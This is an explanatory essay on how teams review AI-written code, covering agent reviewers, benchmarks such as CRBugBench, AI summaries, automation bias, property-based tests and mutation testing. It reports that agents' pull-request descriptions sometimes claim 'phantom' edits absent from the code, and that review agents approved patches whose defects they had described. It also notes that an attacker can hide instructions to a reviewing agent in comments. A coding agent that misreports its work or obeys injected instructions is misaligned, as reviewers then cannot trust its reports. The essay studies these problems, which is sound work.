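At the company whose output doubled, the evidence suggests that changes went unreviewed mostly because people lacked time. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. That share should have grown if agents had produced a flood of trivial changes that nobody needed to read. Because 32% of changes had no human review, at least about a third of those must have been longer than ten lines. Length is a poor guide to danger, but the additional work wasn't routine either, since new features and bug fixes grew faster than documentation,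 cleanup and other maintenance.

The timing also suggests that the company was reacting to a backlog. It began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval late in the period, months after AI review had begun to cover more changes than human review did. The steady three commented reviews per person each month look like the most that reviewers could do. But the published figures don't rule out that reviewers saved those comments for the changes that worried them most.

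In open source, newcomers' code sometimes got less review than established contributors' code, even though the risk would normally call for more. Among merged changes that people had made with an agent, 87% of those from contributors with no earlier code in the project had no outside review, compared with 61% of those from its more established contributors. Gao and colleagues suggest that the newcomers may have been doing easy tasks, but did not check this. Written rules can't explain the pattern, because only 19 of the 145 projects whose documents they examined had any guidance on AI agents, and most of it was about disclosing that agents were used.

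*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. They said they put effort into an AI-authored change when it has a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who will answer questions and maintain the code. Risk affects how much evidence they want, but they are largely judging whether a change is worth their time. These standards protect reviewers from sloppy work better than they protect users from dangerous work, because an agent can easily write a clear description and passing tests for a change that loses money.

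In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a survey published in 2026, 25% of developers reported using AI to decide which edits within a change deserved attention, and 13% reported using it to decide which changes did. Developers who used AI for review also reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews, perhaps because the busiest developers are the most likely to try it.

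A company could check its tiering rule by having people read a random sample of low-tier changes after they merge. If they read 100 and find nothing dangerous, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its low-tier changes are dangerous, or fewer than 5% if its readers catch only 59% of faults. With 800 low-tier changes a week, the 5% limit still allows for up to 40 dangerous ones a week. To lower the limit to one in a thousand at the same catch rate, people would have to read about 5,000 changes without finding a dangerous fault, which means reading every low-tier change for more than six weeks.

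## Handing review to other AI systems

Under a tiering rule, most changes merge after automatic checks, and people review only the dangerous ones. Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, would instead have an AI system review every change and approve nearly all of them without human involvement.

### The case for agents as reviewers

Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than humans. A human reviewer reads a diff, while an agent can also read the full files, the tests, the history of each edited function and the documentation. If it finds a fault, it can write a fix and run the tests without waiting for someone to be free.

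He calls the usual first arrangement, in which agents write code and people approve it, a dead end. Human approval becomes a rubber stamp, and the queue for it grows as fast as the agents' output, so the company gets neither speed nor assurance. He also thinks human review is no longer worth its cost. As agents get better at finding defects, fewer remain for a person to find, but an hour of that person's time costs as much as before.

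Under his proposal, an agent other than the author approves routine features, bug fixes, dependency updates and cleanup. People still review high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. They also review changes when the agent reports that it is unsure or when the change depends on requirements no agent has seen. That last exception could cover a great many changes, because most requests leave some requirement unstated. For example, nobody told the agent that wrote `split` who should pay the extra cent.

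Monperrus suggests catching defects that one agent misses by having several agents review the change and requiring them to agree. He concedes that there is no complete defense against an attacker who hides instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name.

He offers no new data. His evidence on agents' skill at reviewing comes mainly from two papers from 2022 and 2023, which predate today's coding agents, and from rising scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair reported bugs in open-source programs. Those scores measure how well agents write code, not how well they judge it, and may be too high. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that 18.6% of 14,446 patches that had passed the tests in a vetted part of SWE-bench failed a stronger set of tests.

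### How a review agent works

The simplest review agent is a coding agent with different instructions. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* describes how a company can install the agent on the server that runs its automatic checks and prompt it to review another engineer's change. The agent returns its findings in a fixed format, and a script turns them into comments on the relevant lines.

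Older tools gave the model only the diff. A review agent now usually gets the title and description of the change, the diff, and a copy of the whole program that it can search and run. Yang and colleagues logged what ten models did with this access. Most runs began with the diff and the program's history. Reading and searching made up 75% of all steps, and running code only 8%. But running code can settle a question that reading leaves open. In one review of a video downloader, the model fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on nine livestream pages, and found that it worked on only two.

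Commercial tools add more stages. *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for its reviewer, describes several agents that read the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks their findings against how the code behaves and drops false alarms. The tool then removes duplicates, ranks the rest by severity, and posts them as comments. A team can add its own rules in a file, such as a ban on email addresses in log messages.

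Ranking matters because somebody has to check each finding. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI trained its reviewer to report only findings that are worth a developer's time. The expected value of a finding is

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a finding takes 10 minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes in distraction, and catching the bug now saves an hour, the finding is worth reporting when it has more than a 23% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves only 10 minutes, the finding is never worth reporting. OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. That trade-off is sensible for a tool that assists a human reviewer, but less sensible when nobody else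 reads the code.

### Bugs that people had already confirmed

The largest test of review agents is CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private codebases at one company. Each task is a real change that introduced a bug, which a person later confirmed and fixed.

Half of the open-source bugs had been caught in code review. To find these, Yang and colleagues collected review comments that had led the author to revise a change, then used a language model to discard comments about style, naming and other matters that weren't bugs. The other half had slipped through review. To find those, the researchers started from later bug fixes and identified the change that had last edited the lines each fix replaced. This method often picks out a change that didn't introduce the bug, such as one that only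 reformatted the line, so a model checked each match. The researchers examined 40 tasks by hand and found that 37 were valid.

The agent sees the program as it was at the time, without later history, and nobody tells it that there is a bug. Three language models from different companies then compare its findings with the description of the known bug and decide by majority vote whether any finding matches it. The score, called recall at k, is the share of tasks in which the known bug is among the agent's first k findings.

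The best agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and found 71.9% of the open-source bugs within five findings, at an average cost of $2.97 and in about ten minutes. Five months earlier, the best score had been 47.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6. The details make the improvement look less dramatic:

| Model and kind of bug | In the first finding | In the first five | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, bugs caught before the merge | 45.4% | 59.1% | 59.3% |
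| Opus 5, bugs caught before the merge | 48.3% | 79.6% | 86.0% |
| Opus 4.6, bugs found after the merge | 27.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| Opus 5, bugs found after the merge | 36.2% | 64.2% | 68.6% |

If we count only the first finding, the average rose by just 6 points. Most of the gain comes from findings further down the list, and Opus 5 lists about six per change, compared with about two for Opus 4.6. It finds many more bugs, but someone has to read about three times as many findings to benefit.

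The six strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of their runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They missed some bugs because they relied on the author's account of the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a comment in the code both stated what it was supposed to do. Bugs were also harder to find in large changes, as they are for people. The odds of detecting a bug were 2.6 times higher when it was visible in the diff.

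On the company's private code, recall fell by up to 25.5%. The diff showed 23% of the bugs, compared with 46% in open source, but this accounts for about a fifth of the drop. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rest may be because the models lack specialized knowledge that wasn't in their training data. The models may also have seen some of the open-source programs, and even the fixes, during training. The lower figures are the better guide for a company considering a review agent for its own large codebase.

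Yang and colleagues also report that human reviewers and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs. This follows from how they built the benchmark. People caught all of the first half by definition, and the agent caught 64.2% of the second half, which averages to 82.1%. Comparing results by kind of bug is more useful. People did relatively better on code that would be hard to maintain, and agents did relatively better on severe bugs and reliability.

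### False alarms and the bugs nobody found

CRBugBench can't measure the false-alarm rate f, because every change in it contains a bug. Its scoring also doesn't check whether findings other than the known bug are correct. If Opus 5 reports six problems and one is the known bug, it gets the same score whether the other five are real bugs that nobody had noticed or made up. A company that blocked every change on which the agent reported a problem would block nearly all the bad changes, but it might also block nearly all the good ones.

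Evidence from practice suggests that false alarms are common. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, to which developers had replied. Developers rejected 56.3% of these comments. They rejected 7,570, about a quarter of all those studied, because the problem didn't exist. The data end in September 2025, and the share of comments that developers accepted had been rising by about half a percentage point a month. The data also cover only the 9% of CodeRabbit's comments that got a reply, and people may reply mostly when they disagree. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its AI reviewer's comments (Trębacz and colleagues). Neither study gives f, because both count comments rather than changes.

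The bugs in CRBugBench are also a selected sample. Somebody noticed each one, described it in writing and fixed it, so the benchmark has few faults without visible symptoms. Agents did 15 points worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed than on bugs the reviewers had caught, and agents could do worse still on bugs that nobody has found. But the benchmark doesn't count it when an agent finds a bug that people overlooked entirely, so it could also understate what agents find. The 71.9% is therefore not an estimate of d for a team's next thousand changes.

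### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A review agent matters most when a change has passed its tests and is still wrong. Shen and colleagues tested this case in November 2026, using both good and bad changes, so their study measures both d and f. They took 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites, all of which had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. Stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family then reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting for how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the whole program and run their own tests.

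| Model | Wrong patches rejected, out of 55 (low, medium, high effort) | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 18, 29, 30 | 2, 2, 2 | $0.04, $0.09, $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 19, 22, 28 | 2, 3, 3 | $0.02, $0.03, $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 12, 20, 27 | 2, 7, 4 | $0.002, $0.004, $0.008 |

Effort made more difference than the choice of model. Haiku, the smallest of the three models, caught 27 wrong patches at high effort, while Opus at low effort caught 18 and cost more than five times as much. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came from raising its effort from low to medium. At low effort, Opus judged 18 of the 90 patches without reasoning first, and it approved all 18, including six that were wrong.

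No setting caught more than 55% of the wrong patches. At high effort, Opus caught 54.5% of them and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the correct ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a change is bad by 0.48. If 10% of changes are bad, 5.1% of the ones it approves will still be bad. That is close to the 4.6% we calculated for human reviewers from the experiment with planted flaws, but the defects were too different to tell whether Opus or the humans review better.

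The true detection rate could be higher. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stronger test may require something that the bug report did not, so approving the patch may have been reasonable. The report clearly required what the test checked in only six cases, and Opus at high effort rejected five of those patches. After the reviews were done, a language model judged what each report required, and no person checked its judgments. All the patches come from a single program. Shen develops a product that uses this kind of AI review, although the results don't make such review look good.

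Requiring several agents to agree, as Monperrus proposes, would help a little. Requiring approval from both Haiku at high effort and Opus at medium effort would have stopped 34 of the 55 wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus alone. In CRBugBench, merging five reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised recall by 4.7 points at about 5.5 times the cost, while asking one reviewer for a more comprehensive list raised it by 5.3 points with little change in cost. Extra reviewers add little partly because they tend to make the same mistakes.

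### Cost, standards and shared knowledge

Monperrus has good evidence that agent review is cheaper. The Google figures of 3.2 hours and about four changes a week work out to very roughly 48 minutes per human review, or $80 if an engineer's hour costs $100. Anthropic's commercial reviewer costs $15 to $25 per change, and the agents in the two experiments cost far less. He is wrong that agents' reviews are instantaneous, since Anthropic's takes 20 minutes on average, but few colleagues respond that fast. The saving shrinks if people still have to check what the agent reports.

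Monperrus's case is weaker on standards. When developers rejected CodeRabbit's comments about structure and maintainability, the usual reason was that the advice didn't fit how the team wanted to work. Agents may do better if a team writes its conventions down. In *Is Code Review Dead?*, the programmer Bryan Finster explains that he has stopped reading code that passes all of his automatic checks, but he divides the work differently from Monperrus. His agents review only clarity and architecture. He thinks tests, never an agent, should check business logic, because it consists of rules. On that view, a test should catch the lost cent in `split`.

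Monperrus's argument is weakest on what people learn from review. He lists team awareness among review's four purposes but doesn't argue separately that agents can provide it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 62% of developers agreed that reviewing now feels less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One reviewer complained of being "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

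It's still unclear whether having people approve agents' code is a dead end. The backlog is real, and AI review alone doesn't seem to ease it. But the developers in the same survey were still reviewing changes themselves, so the survey can't show what would happen if they stopped. Most of them also felt that AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), which doesn't suggest that human review is about to fail.

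### What is left for the person

In a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey and benefits if the practice looks normal. Few of these organizations seem to have dropped human review, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges.

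People's role in review depends on whether an agent's approval is enough to merge a change. Anthropic's reviewer never approves or blocks a change, and the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call". A person can read the agent's findings and still refuse any change. On Anthropic's own code, the reviewer raised the share of changes that get substantive comments from 16% to 54%. If the agent's approval is enough to merge, as GitHub now allows, people set the rules in advance, handle the cases the agent passes on to them, and repair any damage afterward.

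Such a setup also needs a rule for reviews that don't finish. When Anthropic's reviewer crashes or times out, it reports a neutral result and the change can still merge. That is harmless if a person decides whether to merge, but if nobody does, an unfinished review has to block the merge.

Monperrus relies on agents to call for a person when they are unsure. In the Django experiment, the agents wrongly approved a patch in 290 reviews. In 106 of those, the agent raised no concern, so a person waiting for a warning would never have seen the patch. In another 111, the agent described the actual defect and approved the patch anyway. Sending every approval with a stated concern to a person would have caught many of the wrong approvals, but Shen and colleagues don't report how many correct patches would also have gone to a person.

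Yang and colleagues conclude that agents should work without human review only on narrow, low-stakes changes, and that a person accountable for the result should make the final decision on anything consequential. It is often unclear who that person is. When LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change, who may never have seen the code, and only 14% named the person who approved it.

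A review agent would probably notice that `split` loses a cent, since the fault is visible in a two-line diff. It might still approve the function if the author described it as returning equal shares in whole cents, because 33, 33 and 33 fit that description. If the agent's approval is enough to merge the code, no person can object before a restaurant starts losing money.

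## Giving human reviewers a summary

A reviewer who can't read a whole change might still judge it well from a reliable summary. Under this proposal, a person still approves or rejects every change, but starts from an AI-written summary of what changed, what might break and how risky the change is. They read the code only where the summary gives them a reason to.

Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a team at Google that began giving reviewers summaries after a pull request grew too large for any one reviewer to grasp. Each of the team's pull requests now comes with an AI-written guide, but Boonstra gives no figures on whether reviewers catch more with it. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, propose but have not tested a fuller version, in which specialized agents prepare each change for review and people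 supervise the agents and still make the key decisions.

### What the reviewer might get

The easiest summary to get is the description that the author agent writes when it submits a change. This description can state what the change was meant to do, but it will probably also contain any misunderstanding behind the code. A separate agent can write a new description from the code, but it usually reads the author's version too, and Yang and colleagues saw review agents accept false statements from authors.

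Ranked findings are a list of suspected problems, like the comments that review agents post. They show a reviewer where to look but give no information about the parts of the change without a finding.

A reviewer can also get evidence to check directly, such as a recording of the program running, a log of commands and their output, or an input that makes the program fail. If the log shows that `split(100, 3)` returned 33, 33 and 33, the reviewer can see that the numbers add up to 99, not 100, without trusting anyone's description.

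### The case for summaries

Suppose a change has 2,000 lines, of which 40 affect payments. At 200 lines an hour, reading all of it takes ten hours. If a summary correctly identifies the 40 lines, reading them takes 12 minutes.

Research on human review gives some reason to expect summaries to help. Reviewers need to understand a change to find its defects, and a good explanation can help them understand it. Directing their attention can also help, as Braz and colleagues found when they asked reviewers to look for security problems. But those reviewers had a question to investigate, whereas a summary often tells reviewers the answer.

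A summary that directs a reviewer to 40 of 2,000 lines saves time partly because the reviewer doesn't read the other 1,960. If the fault is in those unread lines, a reviewer who relies on the summary will miss it, however carefully they read the 40.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 changes by five coding agents. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

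score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task

The three parts measure whether the description's length suits the size of the edit, whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. Gong and colleagues counted scores below 0.61 as serious mismatches and found 406 of them, or 1.7% of the changes.

The true rate is uncertain. When the researchers labeled 600 descriptions by hand, they found that the score had caught only 55% of the serious mismatches and that 26% of its flags were wrong. Correcting for both errors gives about 550 mismatches, or 2.4%, but this estimate is rough because they chose the 600 to cover the range of scores and not purely at random. Rates varied by agent, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

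People then classified the faults in 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. The most common fault, at 45%, was a phantom change, an edit that appears in the description but not in the code. Another 22% left out significant edits, and 19% contained placeholder text.

Projects still merged 115 of the 406 changes with serious mismatches (28%), compared with 80% of the others. The rate may be lower because reviewers noticed the mismatches, but some of these changes were probably just unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

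Other studies are more favorable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions generally match their edits, with an average similarity of 0.94 on one measure, compared with 0.93 for people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) finds agents better at describing commits, the individual steps within a change, and people better at summarizing the whole change, which is the summary reviewers need more.

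These methods mostly measure whether the text and the code concern the same things, and by that standard "Divides the bill among n people" is a good match for the faulty `split`. That is different from measuring whether a statement about the program's behavior is true, so the 1.7% doesn't measure how often descriptions mislead reviewers about what code does.

### An experiment with professional developers

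*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of giving people an AI-written review. The researchers recruited 29 developers with professional experience and planted 48 issues in Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The issues included logic errors, duplicated code and documentation that didn't match the program.

The researchers asked each developer for three reviews, one per condition. In one condition, developers started from scratch. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus (then running GPT-4) and could edit, cut or extend it. In the other, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves but presented it as automatic, to simulate a much better AI reviewer. They analyzed 24 reviews from each condition.

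| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With ChatGPT's review, developers reported more issues but found no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.2 for the planted issues, 1.8 for the extra issues people found unaided, and 1.6 for the extra issues from ChatGPT. So ChatGPT's help increased the number of minor findings but not the number of serious ones. For example, ChatGPT missed a critical bug in a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

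The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. The AI reviews saved no time, but we can't conclude that they cost any.

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had found half of the remaining 58%, the same share they found when working alone, the total would have been about 71%, but it was 50%. Part of the gap may exist because people and ChatGPT find the same easy issues. But developers also concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had flagged. Their reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 when they started from scratch, and they kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average.

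Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have inspected the code themselves. This keeps their judgment independent but loses the time that summaries are supposed to save.

The experiment was small enough to miss moderate effects, and GPT-4 is far weaker than current review agents. The condition with the complete list is a better guide to what a stronger agent could do. Developers reported almost everything on the list, which raised detection to 100%, but they still saved no time. The researchers didn't plant any false findings, so the experiment can't show whether developers would have rejected a mistaken review.

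### From critic models to plain evidence

OpenAI had tried a similar approach by training critic models to point out flaws in other models' code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that these critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also made some up. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer made-up bugs, so the human reviewers helped mainly by removing false alarms.

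A later Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), compared different kinds of help for human fact-checkers. The AI checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people got 71.3% right and the AI got 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving these people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%.

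When people saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence as well as the evidence, they relied on the AI too much. As people gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping them, and the forms of help that steered them more toward an answer became harmful.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar pattern on 122 questions where the AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but did not raise it significantly when the AI was wrong.

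A summary that calls a change safe resembles the AI's verdict in these experiments, while a log or a failing input resembles the search results. The same difference plausibly holds for code, but neither study tested code review this way.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for evidence. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the automation didn't report. A reviewer might approve a faulty change because the summary describes it as safe, or miss a fault because the summary doesn't mention it.

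*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 116 respondents in Bangladesh. One developer merged a change after skimming the model's tidy list of edge cases and wrote, "The confident tone did the reviewing for me." Respondents who said they read code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs.

Clear explanations can influence people even when they are comparing the code itself. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 125 people, mostly master's students, chose between pairs of AI-written security fixes that had all passed their tests. Participants favored correct fixes, but also ones with a clear explanation of how they removed the vulnerability. This preference is reasonable, but an agent can write an equally clear explanation for a fix that doesn't work.

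Many reviewers know about the problem. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what most often satisfies them that they have checked a change enough. For AI-authored changes, 55% chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28% for human-authored ones. Only 9% chose an explanation or description. These answers are self-reported, and the growth in silent approvals at the company that doubled its output suggests that busy reviewers may check less than they say.

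*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured what people did when an agent's code was wrong but passed the visible checks. The 36 participants knew some Python and had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks, but in 23 of those they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 30 of these (86%) they recognized the defect. Producing the right evidence was therefore much harder than interpreting it, although people who think of a good test may also be better at understanding its result.

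Accountability may reduce automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors*, gave students and commercial pilots simulated flight tasks with automated aids. People who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This comparison doesn't prove that accountability caused the difference, since careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

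For code review, the finding suggests holding approvers responsible for how they checked a change, for example by asking them to record what they ran or read. Recording only the approver's name doesn't do this. Accountability also can't help a reviewer who has no evidence to check and no time to read the code.

### A summary that fits both versions of `split`

Suppose the summary of the bill-splitting function is "Divides the total evenly, tests pass." That would sound true of both the faulty and the correct version. Both pass if the only test is the one that splits 90 cents among three people. The faulty version also divides 100 cents more evenly, returning 33, 33 and 33, while the correct version returns 34, 33 and 33.

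The effect of a summary on the odds that a change is bad is

odds after reading = odds before × P(summary | bad) / P(summary | good)

where P(summary | bad) is the chance of getting this summary if the change is bad, and P(summary | good) is the chance if it is good. If an agent would write the same sentence for both versions, the ratio is 1 and the reviewer has learned nothing. If 10% of such changes were bad before the reviewer read the summary, 10% of the approved ones will be bad too, however many the reviewer refuses out of general suspicion.

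### Making the claims checkable

A useful summary links each claim to evidence that would look different if the claim were false. The refund example in the table below comes from a task that Dissanayake and colleagues used, in which the agent's code ignored refunds.

| Claim in the summary | Evidence that could look the same if the claim were false | Evidence that would look different |
|---|---|---|
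| The shares add up to the total | The test with 90 cents and three people passes | The output for 100 cents and three people |
| The program subtracts refunds | The supplied example still works | The balance after a charge and an equal refund, which should be zero |
| The change fixes the reported bug | A new test passes | The same test fails on the old code and passes on the new code |

A reviewer who saw the output for 100 cents could reject the faulty `split` in seconds without reading the code. With evidence like this, reviewers also don't have to work out what to test, which is the step where participants in *Looks Fine to Me* most often failed.

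The reviewer still has to know where the evidence came from. The testing software should record the output directly, because an agent that types it into a summary could get it wrong. The reviewer should also be able to rerun the command and try another input.

Linking claims to evidence doesn't reveal what a summary leaves out. An automatically generated list of edited files can expose an edit the description omits, but it can't show that nobody considered a negative total or a bill for zero people. Even with real evidence, the reviewer will approve the faulty version if the agent shows only the result for 90 cents and the reviewer doesn't ask for another amount.

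## Testing stated properties on many generated inputs

A reviewer who sees only that `split` correctly divides 90 cents among three people may never think to try 100 cents. With a property-based test, nobody has to think of that amount. Someone states a rule that every correct result must satisfy, such as "the shares add up to the total", and the computer checks it on hundreds of generated bills. A person could then approve a change by reading a few lines of rules instead of thousands of lines of code.

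### How a property-based test works

Claessen and Hughes introduced property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the statement that such a test samples as

for every x in X: if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))

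Here f is the program and X is the set of possible inputs. The precondition, pre, separates valid inputs from invalid ones. The property, P, is the rule that a valid input and its output must satisfy together. For `split`, x is a total and a number of people, and pre requires the total to be at least zero and the number of people to be at least one. P might be that the shares add up to the total. There are usually too many valid inputs to try them all, so the test tries a sample.

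A generator draws a valid input at random, the program runs on it, and the oracle checks whether P is true. If it is, the generator draws another input, and Hypothesis stops after 100 by default. If P is false, the input is a counterexample, and the tool shrinks it by trying simpler inputs and keeping those that still fail. Suppose the first counterexample is a bill of 73,412 cents for 17 people, where `split` loses six cents. Shrinking would lead to a bill of one cent for two people, each of whom pays nothing, which anyone can see is wrong without reading the code.

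If a fault shows up on a share q of the generated inputs, the chance that N independent inputs reveal it is

1 − (1 − q)^N

`split` fails whenever the total doesn't divide evenly, which happens for about 82% of bills with groups of 1 to 20 people, so three tries would expose the fault more than 99% of the time. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 is harder to find: 100 tries have a 9.5% chance of exposing it, while 10,000 tries would almost certainly do so. Tools improve these odds by favoring values that often cause trouble, such as zero and very large numbers, but a passing test still doesn't prove that the property holds for every input.

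The hard part is thinking of the rules. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, list several kinds to look for, and Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?*, published by the makers of an Amazon coding tool, has a similar list:

| Kind of property | Example |
|---|---|
| Invariant, which holds for every result | At most one direction at a junction has a green light |
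| Round trip | Decoding an encoded message gives back the message |
| Idempotence, where repeating an action changes nothing | Deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once |
| Metamorphic relation between two runs | sin(π − x) equals sin(x), whatever the value is |
| Agreement between two programs | A fast version gives the same answers as a slow, simple one |

### Enough rules to split a bill

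Suppose the only rule is "there are n shares, and none is negative". The faulty `split` passes on every bill. When it returns 33, 33 and 33, for example, there are three shares and none is negative. Generating more inputs would not reveal the fault, because the rule it breaks is missing.

The rule "the shares add up to the total" catches the fault at once. But a function that charges one person for everything would still pass, since 100, 0 and 0 also add up to 100. A further rule, "no two shares differ by more than one cent", excludes that version. In Hypothesis, the whole test looks like this:

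```
@given(total=st.integers(0, 100_000), n=st.integers(1, 20))
def test_split(total, n):
    shares = split(total, n)
    assert len(shares) == n
    assert all(s >= 0 for s in shares)
    assert sum(shares) == total
    assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

The line that starts with `@given` is the generator, and the four assertions are the oracle. If the total is q × n + r cents, with r between 0 and n − 1, the assertions require r people to pay q + 1 cents and everyone else to pay q. The assertion against negative shares is unnecessary because it follows from the others. The assertion about the number of shares is needed because a function that returned a single share of 100 cents would satisfy the other three. The assertions don't specify who pays the extra cent, and neither did the original request.

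Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, describe this narrowing with sets. Let S be the set of correct pairs of input and output, and let A₁ and A₂ be the sets that two valid properties accept. Then

S ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊆ A₁

so adding a valid property can only reduce the room for wrong programs. Their example is sorting, which needs one rule for the order of the items and another requiring that the items stay the same. It is easy to forget one of them. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay that recommends property-based tests for AI-generated code, gives a sample test for sorting that checks only the order. A function that always returned an empty list would pass it.

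### Planting faults to find missing rules

Mutation testing is a way to look for gaps in a set of rules. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant that fails any test is "killed", and one that passes every test "survives". The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. *Incremental mutation testing in the Bitcoin Core* describes how the developers of Bitcoin's main software run such a check every Friday.

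Here is a correct version of `split`:

```
def split(total, n):
    share, extra = divmod(total, n)
    return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (n - extra)
```

It calculates the basic share and the number of leftover cents, then charges one more cent to that many people. Three possible mutants are:

| Mutant | Result for 100 cents and three people | With only "n shares, none negative" | With all four rules |
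|---|---|---|---|
| `share + 1` becomes `share` | 33, 33, 33 | Survives | Killed |
| `share + 1` becomes `share + 2` | 35, 33, 33 | Survives | Killed |
| The two lists swap places | 33, 33, 34 | Survives | Survives |

The mutant that drops the `+ 1` behaves exactly like the agent's faulty version. If it survives, someone can see that a rule is missing without having already noticed the fault. Swapping the two lists makes the last people on the list pay the extra cents, and a person has to decide whether that matters. Some mutants survive because the edit doesn't change what the program does, so someone also has to sort through the survivors. Rerunning the tests for every mutant can take a long time on a large program.

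A high score doesn't show the program is right. If an agent copies its expected numbers from the faulty `split`, its tests will kill most mutants of that function, because almost any edit changes the output from 33, 33 and 33. Mutation testing also can't plant a fault in a feature the agent forgot to write. It is also unclear how well the score predicts whether tests catch real bugs. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) cites research in which the correlation weakened sharply once the researchers accounted for the number of tests.

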